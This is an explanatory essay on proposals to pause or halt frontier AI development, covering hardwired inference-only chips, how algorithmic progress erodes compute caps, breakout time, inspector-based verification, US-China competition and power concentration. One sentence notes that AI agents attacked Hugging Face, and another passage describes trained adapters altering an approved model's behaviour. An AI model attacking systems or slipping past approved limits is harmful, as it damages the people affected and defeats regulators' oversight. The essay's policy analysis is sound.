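In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would rely less on monitoring how people use their chips. Two of the researchers, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to Nautilus, and three of the researchers summarised it in Mint.

1. The United States and China agree to pause, each on the condition that it can verify the other's compliance.
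2. Governments use their hold over the few key suppliers to stop production of chips that can train leading models.
3. Factories make inference-only chips instead. These run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones, and could be designed to run only models that have passed safety standards.
4. Until there are enough of the new chips, governments register the old ones and check that nobody is training on them.
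5. Owners then phase out the old chips, so that nobody can use them to restart the race.

Holliday suggests a pause of about ten years. The article in Mint says it could last longer, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

A chip with a model's weights fixed permanently in its circuits can run the model but not train it. Running the model only requires passing data through the weights. Training also requires working out how each weight contributed to an error and then changing that weight, and the chip's weights cannot be changed.

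Chips with an AI model built into the silicon already exist on a small scale. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one from the Toronto startup Taalas that has a single small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The company claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but independent tests have not yet confirmed this. These chips have had limited appeal because a new model soon makes them obsolete, a disadvantage that a pause would remove.

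Even this chip has a small memory for "adapters", extra weights that adjust how the model behaves. Someone could train an adapter on other hardware and load it, so the model might behave differently than it did when regulators approved it. Regulators could require chips without this feature, but then developers could not easily correct faults they found later.

The more serious gap is that people can get more out of a model without training it further, for example by giving it longer to reason or running thousands of copies together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already finished their training. A hardwired pause would limit how capable the underlying models became, but it would not make the approved models safe. Approved models could also help researchers devise better training methods, which could be used when the pause ends or by anyone with hidden chips.

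### Algorithmic progress against a fixed cap

Better methods steadily reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Suppose it takes R times more compute than the cap allows, and that this requirement falls by a factor of g each year. The cap then keeps the capability out of reach for

T = ln R / ln g

years. If the cap is 100 times too low and the requirement falls threefold a year, this gives 4.605 / 1.099, or about 4.2 years. At sixfold a year, it gives about 2.6.

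| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap 100 times too low | Cap 1,000 times too low | Cap a million times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 17.0 years | 34.1 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |

If progress is threefold a year, making a cap ten times stricter adds only about two years, however strict it already was. Slowing progress would make the cap last much longer, and a halt might well slow it. Researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a new method works at scale, and a cap would prevent those experiments. Less money would flow into the field, and some researchers would leave. If the halt reduced yearly progress from threefold to 1.5-fold, a cap 100 times too low would last for more than 11 years instead of four. However, AI models increasingly do research into new methods themselves,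 and most of the proposed halts would leave them running.

Those enforcing a six-month pause could largely ignore algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by less than half in six months. A permanent halt would have to remain enforceable despite all future progress. Fifty years at the same rate would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Progress would surely run out long before then, but nobody knows how low the requirement could go. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the minimum may be low.

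Authorities can keep lowering the cap, but they then have to police ever smaller machines. If the number of chips needed falls by two-thirds each year, training a model like Astra, which takes 100,000 chips today, could be done on one chip about ten and a half years from now, running for just as long. A superintelligence might need vastly more computing power. A permanent ban would still depend on computing power remaining a bottleneck for decades, which no treaty can guarantee.

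### How much warning a violation would give

A treaty can survive some cheating if the other side has time to respond. *AI breakout time* applies a measure from nuclear arms control, the time between breaking an agreement and getting the forbidden weapon. A high cap on AI development makes this time short, because a cheater starts close to the dangerous level.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that the warning time can also shrink while everyone obeys the rules. It examines a plan in which the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. If both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, a secret project that begins in the fourth year will move much faster than one that begins in the first.

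Suppose a secret project would take 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. If inspectors noticed it after three months and the other country needed six more to respond, the response would come in time. If the cheating country's stock of chips doubled and the project took six months instead, the response would come three months too late. Both countries can foresee this, so one may leave the agreement before the other has broken it. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that cheaper monitoring, a faster response and verified safety commitments can all extend cooperation. The calculation is also a reason to stop producing training chips rather than stop only the training, as the hardwired pause would do.

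The United States could currently cheat much more easily than China could. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. This is reassuring for Washington, but Beijing would need very good evidence that American companies had stopped.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests checking compliance by putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies. They could enter the buildings and read (but not change) messages, work records, code and data on chip use. This access would let them check rules that nobody can verify by counting chips, such as a ban on AI doing AI research autonomously. They would also be well placed to steal the companies' methods, and this risk may be the main obstacle to the idea.

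### Carlsmith on brakes

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safety work takes time, and that humanity needs a way to get more time if it runs short. He thinks people arguing about restraint sometimes don't address this point directly. In his view, anyone who accepts that survival might require slowing AI down, but opposes ever doing so, is in effect saying "our plan is to die" if that situation arises.

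Someone could accept this argument for having the ability to pause or halt AI development without wanting to use it yet. Carlsmith thinks the case for having that ability is quite strong in principle, but he has doubts about whether real governments could create it and whether it would do more good than harm.

Stopping all progress ("red-lighting") is much simpler to organise than approving further steps once they are safe enough ("green-lighting"), since inspectors only have to establish that nobody is training new systems. To approve a new system, an international body has to judge whether it is safe, which may be difficult without seeing the algorithms its developers want to keep secret. Safety research complicates a halt further, because somebody has to decide which experiments are allowed.

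Carlsmith warns that stopping first and settling the rest later works only if the stop is effective everywhere for a long time. If hidden projects keep advancing, governments will soon have to decide which of their own projects may resume, perhaps before they have agreed on how to judge them.

He also thinks algorithms are much harder to restrain than chips. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement becomes more dangerous, at least if whoever controls it can get the best ones. Restraint can also backfire by concentrating power, helping authoritarian states gain ground, or provoking a political backlash. He is somewhat more hopeful about regulation within one country than about international agreements, and despite his doubts he thinks people should try hard.

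### Rivals who carry on

A company or country that stops alone may lose its lead without making the world safer. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced pause would hurt them and help their competitors. AI companies have also committed a great deal of money. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026.

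A country could also slow AI development without stopping it completely. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out options for slowing American companies, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes several of them in more detail. One is a temporary pause during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Another would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A third would require companies to do their AI research with models at least nine months old.

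In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published estimates of how such a slowdown would affect Chinese companies. It estimates that they are now six or seven months behind the American leaders. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies seem to recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. They also benefit from published research, stolen secrets and training data that gets cheaper after a few months. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans in these ways.

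If the leader slows down, its followers have less to copy. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the United States' lead, though ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it, because each improvement in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of American to Chinese compute, halving American compute would reduce the ratio from 16 to 8 and the underlying lead from 13 months to just under 10.

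These figures depend heavily on how much distillation helps, and there is little evidence on that. Anthropic says its new defences may have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences keep working, Chinese companies will fall further behind whether or not American companies slow down, but delaying releases will do less to hold them back.

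ChinaTalk's argument covers a slowdown but not a complete stop. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had halted. The leading country could therefore halt alone for several months without losing its lead, and perhaps use the time to negotiate, but a halt of decades would need its rivals to agree.

The hardwired pause proposal argues that agreement is possible because the countries would be playing a repeated game. A state that gained something by cheating this year could lose more in later years if cooperation collapsed. This argument is standard and sound for most treaties, but it is weaker here because a state that expects to win a decisive advantage by cheating may not expect any later rounds.

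### A jump when the pause ends

Opponents of a pause have long worried that it would replace gradual progress with a sudden leap. Chips would get cheaper and methods would improve while nobody trained a large model, and when the pause ended, companies would rush to use several years of progress at once. Astral Codex Ten calls this worry a "compute overhang". Gradual progress seems safer because people can find and fix problems in each model before building the next.

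AI may be unusually prone to building up an overhang during a pause. A reader commented on the AI Impacts blog that many technologies would not do so, because their progress depends on research on the technology itself. AI may instead depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

If efficiency tripled each year during a five-year pause, the same chips could accomplish 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times as much by the end. Regulators could avoid most of this jump by raising the cap slowly. If they let effective compute (raw compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) rise tenfold a year, the 243-fold increase would take about two years and five months. But inspectors would have to stay in place throughout that period, when companies would have the most to gain by ignoring them.

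A hardwired pause would reduce the hardware part of the jump, since there would be no large stock of training chips when the pause ended. Chip designers would still learn from ten years of making inference chips, and some of that knowledge would probably carry over to training chips.

### Power and surveillance

Carlsmith's greatest worry about international restraint is that it could concentrate power. Whoever decides which systems are safe enough to build also decides who gets to build them. The hardwired pause could also concentrate commercial power. If no new frontier models can appear, the companies that own the existing ones could become what the proposal's authors call "privileged monopolists", unless regulation stops them from exploiting their position.

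Barnett and Scher answer that the alternatives are worse. If one country won the race and then stopped everyone else, its power would be far less accountable than a treaty that bound its members equally. They think a shared Off Switch carries relatively little risk of authoritarian control. But in their own table, they rate a Halt as a medium risk for locking the world into something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship. That is lower than their rating for an American race to dominance, but the same as for continuing with light regulation.

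The smaller a dangerous project can be, the more surveillance a halt requires. Today governments would mainly have to monitor chip factories, data centres and a few thousand employees, and most people would never notice. If algorithmic progress made a single rack of chips dangerous, governments would have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses too. Whether people would accept that would probably depend on how frightened they were.

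### Safety research without new models

Some safety researchers need to study the most capable models, and a halt would stop anyone from building better ones. In 2023, Amodei made this point about a pause, though he now thinks current models offer plenty to work on. MIRI's draft treaty and the hardwired pause would let people keep using existing models, so safety research would suffer later, once researchers had learned what they could from those models. It could suffer sooner under Barnett and Scher's Halt, which also covers deploying the most advanced models.

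The choice of design matters because much alignment research involves training models. When Chen and colleagues used AI agents to correct known faults, the agents trained small models for about half an hour at a time. MIRI's limit would allow runs of that size, but inference-only chips would not. Adjusting a model as large as Opus 4.8 might be impossible under either restriction.

The hardwired pause proposal includes "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training chips for declared and transparent work. This would help, but it would also concentrate many of the world's remaining training chips in a few places, among people with the skill to misuse them. A preserve might be the best place to solve the control problem and also the most likely place for someone to build a system the treaty forbids.

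### American and Chinese policy in December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has adopted a pause. In June, Trump signed an executive order giving officials 30 days to conduct a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before their release, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). This review delays release but does not limit training. US officials have repeatedly argued that any slowdown could give China a decisive advantage.

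American politics may be shifting toward restrictions on AI. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections and that some lawmakers want a dedicated Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. However, Trump opposes broad restrictions and could veto a bill imposing them. Sanders and congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, separately from the Sanders–Casar bill, outlawing the construction of more AI computing capacity in the United States and banning related exports. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* dismisses both this proposal and a treaty, arguing from the nuclear record that American power has restrained other countries far more than agreements have. If so, restraining China would be particularly hard, because it is not an ally that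 relies on American protection.

China has also declined to slow its companies through regulation. Chinese experts have reason to be suspicious of American calls for a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares days before its appeal in June. The two governments have a dialogue on AI, and Trump said he had discussed cooperation on safety during his visit to Beijing. The American think tank IFP wants officials to use the dialogue to agree on guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. That work would take time even if both sides already wanted a pause. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part of the plan, but that it could change within months if AI-enabled cyberattacks became bad enough.

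### What weighs against delay and what weighs against abandonment

The worries that AI could advance suddenly when a pause ends, and that safety researchers need better models to study, apply mainly to a delay. A delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to learn how to control AI and can then restart development without losing control. People who want to abandon superintelligence because they believe it can't be controlled don't plan to restart and don't need better models to study. A sudden jump would matter to them only if the ban failed, but it could then be very large.

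Algorithmic progress is a much bigger problem for a permanent ban than for a temporary pause. A government that wants a ten-year pause can set a low cap on computing power, lower it once or twice, and hope that the pause itself slows research. A permanent ban has to keep working even if the necessary hardware becomes cheap and common, and no existing design shows how it could.

Rivalry between countries threatens a permanent halt more than a pause. A country with a lead can slow down for months without anyone's agreement, and two countries can pause for years if they can monitor each other. A permanent halt requires every country that could build advanced AI to keep complying, including those that gain the ability later, and it has to last through future generations of leaders.

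Delay and abandonment also both risk concentrating power, but in different ways. A delay eventually needs an authority to decide who may build superintelligence, and that permission could be the most valuable ever granted. Abandonment needs no such authority because nobody would be allowed to build it, but it may need surveillance that has no end date and expands as the technology improves.
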